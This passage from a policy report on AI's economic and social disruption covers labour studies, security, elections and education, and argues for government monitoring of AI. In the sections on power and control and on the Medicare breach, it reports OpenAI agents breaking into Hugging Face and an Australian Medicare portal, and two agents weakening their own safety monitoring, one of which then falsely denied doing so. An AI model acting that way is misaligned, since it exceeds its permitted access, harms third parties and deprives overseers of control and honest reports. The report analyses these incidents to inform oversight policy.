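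Employment grew at both kinds of firm. The 8% is the distance from a projected trend, so it is only as reliable as the projection. A firm that expanded quickly after the pandemic might have slowed in 2023 anyway. Adopters also tend to be larger and more productive than other firms. When the economists reweighted the comparison to make the two groups more alike, the estimate rose to about 14%.

Yet Bonin and colleagues found no visible effect on Danish employment as a whole, or on the employment rate of young Danes. They suggest that AI is spreading slowly compared with ordinary job turnover, so people whom employers adopting AI would have hired find work elsewhere. Aarhus University's *AI and Its Impact on Jobs, Skill Requirements, and Wages* also reports no fall in the total number of jobs, but a significant drop among young people in professions highly exposed to AI. Economists at the European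 Central Bank concluded in March 2026 that AI was not yet replacing jobs in Europe, according to the Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026).

The Danish studies disagree about whether firms that adopted AI drove the fall in early-career jobs in exposed occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard also found a fall, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not drive it, according to Empirical Economics of AI, an online collection of research notes. Bonin and colleagues find the fall at adopting firms. The results may differ because Humlum and Vestergaard rely on what workers report about their workplaces, while Bonin and colleagues use what firms report about themselves. Until someone reconciles the two results, the Danish evidence that AI caused the fall in hiring is weaker than it looks from the 8% figure.

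### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in September 2026, according to official figures in Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026). At that rate, companies have blamed AI for about one in every 320 layoffs and discharges.

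The monthly figures vary widely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which keeps a separate count, recorded 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, about 40% of all cuts announced that month. In October it recorded 1,265. This thirtyfold drop is too large to reflect a change in AI's usefulness, so the count must depend heavily on which large companies are cutting staff and how they explain the cuts.

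Some of these explanations are doubtful. A company that hired too many people in 2021, or whose sales are weak, may prefer to tell investors that it is modernising, a practice that critics call "AI washing". Other companies cut jobs to help pay for AI computing, not because AI can do the work. The real reason can be hard to identify. Amazon, for example, cut more than 30,000 jobs between October 2025 and early 2026, during a big push into AI, but gave bureaucracy as the reason, according to Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*.

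The count also misses many lost jobs because it leaves out firms that freeze hiring or let teams shrink as people leave. Goldman Sachs used its own model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June 2026, more than twice the average in its layoff count. In August the bank still said the effects were limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that by late October the bank had also seen them in finance, telecoms and administrative services.

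People who lose their jobs may be having a harder time than the small total suggests. Goldman Sachs found that displaced workers were taking about five weeks longer to find a job, with those aged 35 and over worst affected (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). So although young people bear most of the fall in hiring, layoffs hurt older workers more.

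AI has also created jobs. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend. These jobs don't make up for the layoffs, because few people who lose jobs such as marketing assistant retrain as electricians, and the construction work ends when the data centres are finished.

AI is holding back employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, according to Goldman Sachs. Payroll records used by Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that employment of young customer service workers has fallen. Employment of older customer service workers has stayed fairly stable or grown, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford University.

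### Productivity and output

Firms' reports suggest that AI has done little for productivity so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Around 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives may overlook small gains, though, particularly if staff use AI without telling them.

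*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, 2026) uses the accounts of more than 12,000 firms and estimates that adopting AI raised labour productivity at European firms by 4%, with no loss of jobs. Successful firms are more likely to adopt AI, so simply comparing adopters with other firms would exaggerate its effect. To avoid this, the economists predicted each European firm's adoption from that of similar American firms. This method works only if the European firms predicted to adopt AI had no other reason to become more productive at the same time.

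A 4% productivity gain at firms that adopt AI would be hard to see in national statistics. Lichtenberg cites Census Bureau figures that 25% of American workplaces were using AI in late 2026. If those workplaces produced a quarter of national output and each became 4% more productive, national productivity would be 1% higher, or about 0.3 percentage points a year since ChatGPT's launch. Productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next. Carollo and colleagues' finding that national effects have been small is therefore compatible with real gains inside firms.

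High AI adoption has not produced an obvious national boom in Denmark either. Productivity there grew by an average of 0.5% a year over five years, according to Abildgren and Jensen of the central bank in *Kunstig intelligens kan løfte produktiviteten i dansk økonomi* ("AI can raise productivity in the Danish economy"). Part of that period came before most firms had adopted AI, so the figure is weak evidence about what AI can do.

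Workplace experiments have found much larger time savings, such as the 45% on consulting and analysis tasks, but such tasks may take up only a few hours of a person's week. People may also spend the saved time checking the output or doing extra work. Wilkins cites data from the workplace analytics company ActivTrak showing that AI users worked 90 minutes a day longer than non-users. Busy people may be keener to try AI, so the data don't prove that AI lengthens the workday, but they are a reason not to assume that every hour saved on a task means one less hour of paid work.

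So far, AI's most visible effect on output has come from investment. American spending on AI hardware is $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, a rise equal to 2.1% of GDP. The boost to GDP is smaller, because firms import much of the hardware and GDP excludes imports. Building a data centre also adds to GDP, whether or not the centre later makes anyone more productive.

### Why the studies disagree

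Many studies measure exposure to AI rather than its use. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) used records of Claude use to compare 321 American occupations between 2015 and 2025. It found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the most affected occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found an effect on employment but little effect on wages.

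This is partly because Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, looked at workers of all ages together, which would mostly hide a fall in employment among people in their early twenties. Their wage result is also hard to attribute to AI, because the largest fall was among service workers, whose pay had risen unusually fast after the pandemic and might have slowed down anyway.

Even studies that look beyond a job's exposure to AI classify jobs differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that American employment fell where AI replaces human work and held up where it assists people. Bonin and colleagues describe the jobs that suffered in Denmark as both "AI-substitutable" and highly exposed to augmentation, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat as opposites.

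Studies also differ in whether they can detect a fall in hiring. Suppose a firm has 100 junior analysts, and 30 of them leave or are promoted each year. If it hires 20 replacements instead of 30, it will have 90 juniors after a year without dismissing anyone. A count of layoffs would miss this fall, and so would a survey of chatbot users and non-users, because everyone in the survey has a job. Payroll records would show the fall, but not what happened to the ten people who would otherwise have been hired. This is how Humlum and Vestergaard can find no effect on workers' pay while other researchers find fewer young people in the same kinds of job.

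The hardest problem is separating AI's effects from those of other changes that happened around the same time. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology firms were ending a pandemic hiring spree, and remote work may have made firms less willing to hire beginners who need supervision. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in the relevant respect. The table shows the difference in employment growth between the groups most and least exposed to AI, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with records going back to 2018. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the study's standard errors.

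| What the comparison holds constant | Difference in growth (percentage points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make almost no difference, though the measure of sensitivity to them comes from before 2020 and mostly captures goods-producing industries. Remote work explains little here, but Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found in 2026 that it explained much more in data from online career profiles and job adverts.

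Controlling for education halves the gap. The smaller figure is closer to AI's effect if the market for graduates weakened for unrelated reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect, and the larger figure is better. Economists cannot tell from the data which interpretation is right, because hardly any occupations with many graduates have low exposure to AI.

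The pandemic also distorted the starting point. Exposed occupations gained 13 percentage points on the others by mid-2020, because office staff could work from home, and have since lost about 30. Roughly 13 of those 30 points reversed the earlier gain. By late 2022 the two groups were back to their old relationship, so a return to normal cannot explain the further 17-point fall over more than three years.

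*Research on AI and the labor market*, a review for Brookings, calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. That is a fair judgement of how much AI has caused, but the fall in young people's employment in work exposed to AI appears in both American payroll data and Danish registers. The official American survey also shows it in white-collar industries. AI is probably one of the causes, and it could account for anything from a small part of the fall to most of it.

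### What the calm implies about the future

The national figures show that the AI that firms were using by mid-2026 had not put millions of Americans out of work, so claims that mass unemployment had already begun were wrong. Denmark shows that an economy can absorb a noticeable fall in hiring at firms that adopt AI when other employers are expanding.

Damage to a small group is hard to see in national figures, however. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. Even the full shortfall in their employment is therefore at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample, spread over three and a half years. Total employment at the same firms grew by 6%, so the total alone would not have revealed one of the largest changes in the data.

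The evidence also covers older AI systems and limited use. Humlum and Vestergaard's main results stop two years after ChatGPT's launch, and the Danish central bank's records end in 2025, before agents that can work unaided for many hours were widely used. Three quarters of American workplaces still reported no AI use in late 2026, so small national effects do not rule out even the extreme scenario for 2030.

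Displaced or unhired workers have found other jobs so far, but adoption has been slow and data-centre construction has been booming. They might not fare as well in a larger shock. If many employers cut hiring at once, fewer others would be expanding, and a fall in AI investment could eliminate the construction jobs at the same time.

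## What disruption could AI cause beyond the economy?

AI can harm people even when it doesn't affect their jobs. Criminals can use it to break into a hospital's computers, and fake AI-generated videos can mislead voters. Evidence on these harms is less complete than evidence on jobs, because few of them are tracked by anything like a monthly payroll survey.

### Security

Most software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider steal data or take control of a machine. AI models can search large amounts of code for these flaws quickly, which helps defenders repair them. But once a repair is published, attackers can also use AI to compare the old and new versions, find the flaw, and write an attack before everyone has installed the update.

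The number of recorded security flaws has risen faster than specialists expected. In mid-2026, forecasters at FIRST, an association of security teams, found the count 46% above their original forecast and on course for about 66,000 that year, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). By mid-November the count had passed 100,000, more than double the 2025 total. The security firm VulnCheck says researchers found most of these flaws with AI's help, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*.

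Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributes part of the rise in recorded software flaws to GitHub and VulnCheck adding old ones, and reports that the number defenders must fix urgently had stayed flat.

Attackers use only a small fraction of known software flaws. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck's Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws that were first known to be exploited in the first half of the year. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of newly published flaws grew by 45%. The ratio of exploited to published flaws was 1.4%, down from 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers had exploited flaws found with AI at about the same rate (14 of 1,061, or 1.3%).

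The 1.4% share of published flaws that attackers exploited offers limited reassurance, because it can fall even as attacks increase if the number of published flaws grows faster. If the share stayed the same as the number of published flaws passed 100,000, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 by mid-November, compared with 495 by the end of June. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) uses a narrower count and reports an increase, with 141 flaws exploited from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

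Attackers also seem to be getting faster. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double* (Greig, 2026) describes a flaw that an AI agent found in BeyondTrust software. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more followed within a week. Garrity finds that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. Meanwhile, the median time organisations took to install fixes rose from 32 days to 43, according to the security firm Tenable's summary (2026) of a Verizon report.

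The most useful warning sign may be the number of flaws that attackers exploit within a month of publication, before most organisations have repaired them. Attackers exploited about 200 such flaws in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025.

An attack with a biological weapon would be much rarer and could be far worse. Making a dangerous virus takes both knowledge and laboratory skill, and AI might supply the knowledge and help a beginner acquire the skill. Two experiments with AI models from 2025 gave very different results. In one, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), beginners attempted difficult biology problems at a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. But the experiment had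 only 57 participants, and none did laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in which 153 beginners attempted tasks resembling the steps for making a virus in a real laboratory. Only 5.2% of the group with AI (four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it (five people). These numbers are too small to rule out a real benefit. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

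*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. The laboratory result therefore does not prove some commentators' claim that hands-on skill is the main barrier. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence about current AI. A repeat in which beginners with AI clearly did better than those without it would be a serious warning.

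Known cases of misuse are few and hard to interpret. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in one case, the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. Legitimate scientists also do such research, so intent is hard to establish. Anthropic said the cases did not show an imminent threat, but that groups linked to hostile states routinely bypassed its access controls.

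Specialists disagree about the danger of AI-assisted bioweapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey in which 70% of more than 100 national security experts thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within three years. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (MIT Technology Review Japan, 2026) reports that quite a few scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient.

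### Public information and elections

AI makes it cheap to produce a realistic video of something that never happened. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). This was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies that groups spent about $60,000 that year. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party paid for about 90% of the advertisements.

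Many political advertisements made with AI simply used it in place of stock footage. Others were deceptive, such as a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October. More than 70% did not disclose the use of AI, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

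Spending doesn't show that the advertisements changed any votes, and older research suggests that most would have had little effect. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments run during the 2016 presidential campaign, in which an advertisement changed voting intentions by less than one percentage point on average. AI makes advertisements cheaper to produce, but that alone doesn't make them more persuasive.

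Conversations with chatbots may be more persuasive. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had people talk to chatbots that argued for a candidate. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. However, the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, whereas a campaign would first have to persuade voters to do so.

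Fakes could also make true recordings easier to deny. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, found that American politicians could recover some support by calling a written report of a scandal fake, but not when people had seen a video. If later experiments found that the tactic had begun to work for video too, voters would be losing one of their best ways to hold politicians to account.

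### Personal life and education

A chatbot is always available and rarely disagrees, so some people may turn to it instead of friends. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, as 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

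This correlation doesn't show that AI made them lonely, because lonely people have more reason to seek out a companion. Experiments have had mixed results. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness in the short term. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), a four-week trial with 981 adults, found that the heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use.

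For now, most young people have not replaced their friends with AI, since 93% of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. A fall in that share would be worrying, especially if surveys that followed the same people over several years found that their friendships faded after they began using AI.

AI could harm education by giving pupils answers without the effort that produces learning. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this in an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved many more problems, but then did 17% worse than other pupils in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

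Trials reported in 2026 also had mixed results:

| Trial | How students used the tutor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, eight weeks | Teachers led its use | Mathematics scores 0.26 standard deviations higher |
| 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Optional, and students seldom used it | Small gains, similar to those without the AI tutor |
| 30 instructors at a US university | Available within the course | Final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower |

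The first result comes from Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026), which tested Google's own product. The others come from *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) and *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026). The trials differ in the students' ages, the tutor and the measure of success, so they cannot show whether AI tutors work in general, but they are consistent with the idea that teachers' involvement matters. Schools would have reason to worry if homework marks kept rising while results in supervised exams fell.

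### Power and control

Training the most capable AI systems takes money and computing power that few organisations have. The Government Office for Science expects the frontier market to remain highly concentrated towards 2030, and much of the gain to go to the leading firms, their investors and whoever controls key inputs. Countries without such firms would depend on access to foreign technology.

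Competition from less advanced models could limit this concentration of power. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system that cost a fraction as much to train as its Western competitors. China has since led in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Concentrated power would become more dangerous if open-weight models fell further behind the best models, or if firms and governments began to keep the best models for themselves.

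People could also lose influence without any firm or state setting out to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its population healthy and educated. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, it would have less reason to do so. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public debate, making it harder for voters to reverse the change.

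Critics reply that people would still have votes and property, and that AI systems could help people defend their interests if the systems served them faithfully. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to spread over decades and more human work to consist of supervising it. Norway shows that a state with large oil revenues can still serve its citizens well, though its democratic institutions were strong before it found the oil. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is plausible, but it rests more on reasoning and historical parallels than on measurements. Governments could look for early signs by tracking the share of tax revenue that comes from wages and how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendation.

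A more immediate loss of control occurs when an AI agent does something nobody asked it to do. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach took hours and would probably have taken a person weeks, according to Carrier Management (2026). OpenAI had removed the usual safeguards because it intended the agents to stay in an isolated test environment. Another of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

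Nineteen published cases are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is, because the number depends on what a company notices and chooses to disclose. An agent that pursues its task recklessly also differs from one that seeks power. But interference with human oversight is a bad sign in either case, and it has already happened. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that two agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it.

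### Public opinion

Public opinion can change how disruptive AI becomes. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of American adults hold this view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% say development is too slow. Such views can lead legislators to act or customers to refuse AI services. The Government Office for Science treats public trust as one of the uncertainties that will determine how widely people use AI.

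So far, unease about AI hasn't stopped people from using it. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users worldwide by late 2025. People can also express concern to a pollster without acting on it, and voters may care more about prices or health care. Public pressure over AI would become much stronger if the issue began to decide elections, or if large numbers of people stopped using services that relied on AI.

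### How job losses could make other harms worse

The China shock changed politics as well as employment. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) found in *Importing Political Polarization?* that places more exposed to Chinese imports became more likely to elect politicians further from the centre. Mostly white areas turned to conservative Republicans, and areas where minorities were the majority turned to liberal Democrats. Job losses from AI could polarise politics in a similar way, at a time when fabricated videos make it harder for voters to agree on what is true.

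Job losses would also weaken people's bargaining power. If workers' share of national income fell too, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, a government that relied on taxing wages would have a smaller tax base to support more unemployed people, and would depend more on the companies that owned the AI. Hiring of young software developers has fallen, and firms that train fewer beginners now may later lack experienced people to repair software or check an agent's work.

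These combinations don't require AI to become much more capable. In "Open Frontier", one of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios, AI progress slows, but many people still lose their jobs and many of the harms are hard to contain with security measures.

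## Should governments pay to monitor AI, and why?

Governments pay statisticians to count prices, jobs and infections because the figures help them decide what to do. The argument for tracking AI in the same way depends on five claims:

1. AI could cause large disruption.
2. Preparing for it may take longer than the disruption takes to arrive.
3. AI developers know more about their systems than governments do.
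4. Firms publish too little of what they know, or present it selectively.
5. With better information, governments would make different decisions.

The last claim has the least evidence behind it, and if it is false, the money is wasted.

### From possible disruption to better decisions

Monitoring makes sense even if large disruption is unlikely. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave rapid AI progress by 2030 an average chance of 14%. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for that year, unemployment is nearly 12%. Governments routinely protect people against less likely events. For example, many plan flood defences around a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year.

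A government that waits to see whether disruption from AI will be mild or extreme before it starts drafting a law could easily finish too late. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, almost all the divergence between a mild outcome and an extreme one comes between 2027 and 2030. Some preparation is quick. In March 2020 the US Congress approved emergency payments to households about two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over COVID-19. But laws and training programmes take much longer. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT appeared, and three years later Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, still expected the rules to take effect only in 2026 or 2027.

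Developers have information that no official survey collects. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, counting only agents that staff were using interactively. Over the same period, junior jobs fell as a share of the technical positions the company was hiring for. Labour statistics don't record hours worked by software, so only the company could have published the comparison of agent and employee hours.

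But developers don't know everything. Anthropic cannot see what happens to a graduate it doesn't hire, whereas a government can use tax records to check whether that person found another job. Howell adds that even insiders are still learning what their systems can do.

Information about AI is also partly a public good, because many people can use it at once and it is hard to restrict to those who pay. A developer that studies how many junior jobs its agents replace pays for the study, while colleges, unions and finance ministries get most of the benefit. The developer may also have reasons to withhold information. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) accepts that such reasons can be good, but points out that they leave companies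 to decide what governments know.

Four people told WIRED that OpenAI had also grown reluctant to publish findings about AI's possible harm to the economy, and OpenAI replied that it had only widened its economic research team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Tom Cunningham, the economist who compared forecasts of AI growth, left the company over the matter. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm".

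These are allegations from mostly anonymous sources, and companies do publish unwelcome findings, such as Anthropic's hiring data and its scenario of mass unemployment. A company may even gain by exaggerating disruption, if investors take it as proof that the product is powerful. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company's data are slanted, or in which direction, which is a reason to want a second source.

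### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British Royal Commission thought the most serious problem with cars was dust from untarred roads. Before congestion and exhaust fumes became serious, people had built suburbs and industries around driving.

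An insurer that gave its storm claims to an AI agent last month can still return them to its claims handlers. After five years that will be hard, because the handlers will have left, nobody will have trained replacements, and competitors will have cut their prices to match. A rule requiring a person to approve every refusal would therefore cost little if it were introduced in the first year, but far more if it were introduced in the sixth.

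Monitoring can help people recognise harm sooner, but it doesn't remove the dilemma, because earlier recognition helps only if the technology is still practical to change. Collingridge had little faith in predicting a technology's effects and preferred to keep technologies easy to change. That approach works better alongside monitoring, since a government that is able to change a technology still has to notice when it should.

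### The 2021 proposal

Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments need not have been surprised by face recognition or deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with AI), because researchers had worked on the underlying technology for more than a decade and published their progress. Officials who followed that research could have considered the consequences before the products spread.

Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments track both the AI systems already in use and the research that would lead to new ones. For systems in use, governments would test products for bias and reliability, record cases of harm, and count how many firms in each industry had adopted AI. For research, they would follow test results, publications, and who controlled the main inputs, such as computing power and skilled people. In their proposal, governments could contract out some of the work but should set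 its aims and keep the core data themselves. Whittlestone and Clark expected this to tie the results more closely to decisions and to give the civil service people who understood the technology.

They also warned that a government might set up a measurement body that had no connection to the right departments and did not produce the information those departments needed. To avoid this, they recommended starting with small pilot projects, each addressing a specific policy problem for a department that wanted the answer.

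Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to examine only what was commercially available, with no more access to corporate information than an ordinary customer would have. This made the plan cheap and unintrusive, but it left out AI systems that developers use internally. That omission matters more now than it did when they made the proposal. In June 2026, one of those internal systems broke into an Australian government website.

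### The Medicare breach

OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked some of the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

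| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 92 |
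| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI sent its email to a mailbox for security tips from the public. The company found the breach while reviewing billions of agent runs, which partly explains the first delay but not why it then waited another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. It later admitted to an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

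The direct damage seems to have been slight. The agent read parts of some program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that investigators had found no evidence of access to personal information. The breach is strong evidence that important information can fail to reach a government, but it doesn't show that the delay caused serious harm.

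Different measures would have shortened different parts of the delay. A legal duty to report within three days of discovery would have saved about 26 of the 29 days between OpenAI's record of the breach and its email. Better procedures inside the government would have saved most of the next nine days. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, when perhaps nobody knew. OpenAI would have had to watch its agents more closely, or Services Australia would have had to watch its own servers more closely, since the agency didn't notice the break-in either.

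Australia already had a public body for AI safety, but it was among the last to find out about the incident. This is close to the failure that Whittlestone and Clark had warned about. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet investigated the government's response. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that officials had well-tested procedures for malicious attacks, but not for a new kind of incident like this one. Because they were unsure how new it was, they didn't consider its wider implications early. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines, on the grounds that developers have the best view of how their models behave.

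### Whittlestone and Clark's predictions

Whittlestone and Clark made three predictions about what would happen if governments ignored their proposal. Events up to 2026 are only a rough test of these predictions, because governments adopted parts of the proposal. For example, the UK began testing advanced models in 2023.

One prediction was that companies would exploit the lack of monitoring to release technology that harmed third parties, and that governments would lack the tools to respond. Third parties have been harmed: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Medicare, and Australia's procedures didn't suit the case. But these agents were not products on the market, and nothing in the record suggests that OpenAI took advantage of weak oversight to release them. The company treated the Medicare breach as "misaligned" activity, meaning that it had not intended the agent to behave that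 way. The prediction was right that governments would lack the tools to respond, but these cases don't support its claim about companies' motives.

They also expected the knowledge gap between companies and governments to widen, so that unpleasant surprises would lead to rushed, badly informed laws. There has since been such a surprise. In July, an ABC interviewer asked the Prime Minister of Australia about an OpenAI model that had gone rogue in a security test (*Radio interview*). Neither the interviewer nor the Prime Minister could have known that another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system the month before.

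The evidence for hurried lawmaking is weaker. The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese ordered an urgent review on 24 September and presented its findings less than seven weeks later, along with plans for an AI safety regulator. The plans included significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). But the government had decided on national AI laws before it disclosed the breach. The transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* after an earlier meeting with state leaders gives early 2027 as the date for them. If anything, Australia has been slow to require reporting. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but this created no duty to report and set no date for one, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18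 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

The remaining prediction was that others would fill the information gap, most likely with privately funded measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests. Companies have filled much of it. The Anthropic Economic Index shows how people use Claude in every US state and in hundreds of occupations. Anthropic's *Economics* page describes part of the team's mission as "Producing reliable data to guide policy", which is what a national statistical office does. In 2026 the company combined this team with two others in an institute with about 30 staff, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the prediction, heads the institute, which Anthropic says has information that only the builders of advanced AI possess.

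The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's charitable arm, expects to spend at least $1 billion over the next year on four areas, including jobs and economic impact, according to its job advertisement *Head of Econ Lab*.

Independent researchers now depend on this material. The American studies by Edlich and Slok and by Brynjolfsson and colleagues both used Anthropic's records. The prediction was therefore right about who would pay. Whether the results serve "narrow commercial interests" remains disputed, and outsiders could settle it only with data that the companies have not published.

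### What a warning is worth

Economists value information by asking how much it would improve people's decisions. The following example uses invented amounts, but the method applies to any warning system.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause severe disruption within a few years. It could spend $20 billion preparing, perhaps by expanding colleges so that they can retrain many people at once. The preparation would save $120 billion if severe disruption comes, but the $20 billion would be wasted if it doesn't.

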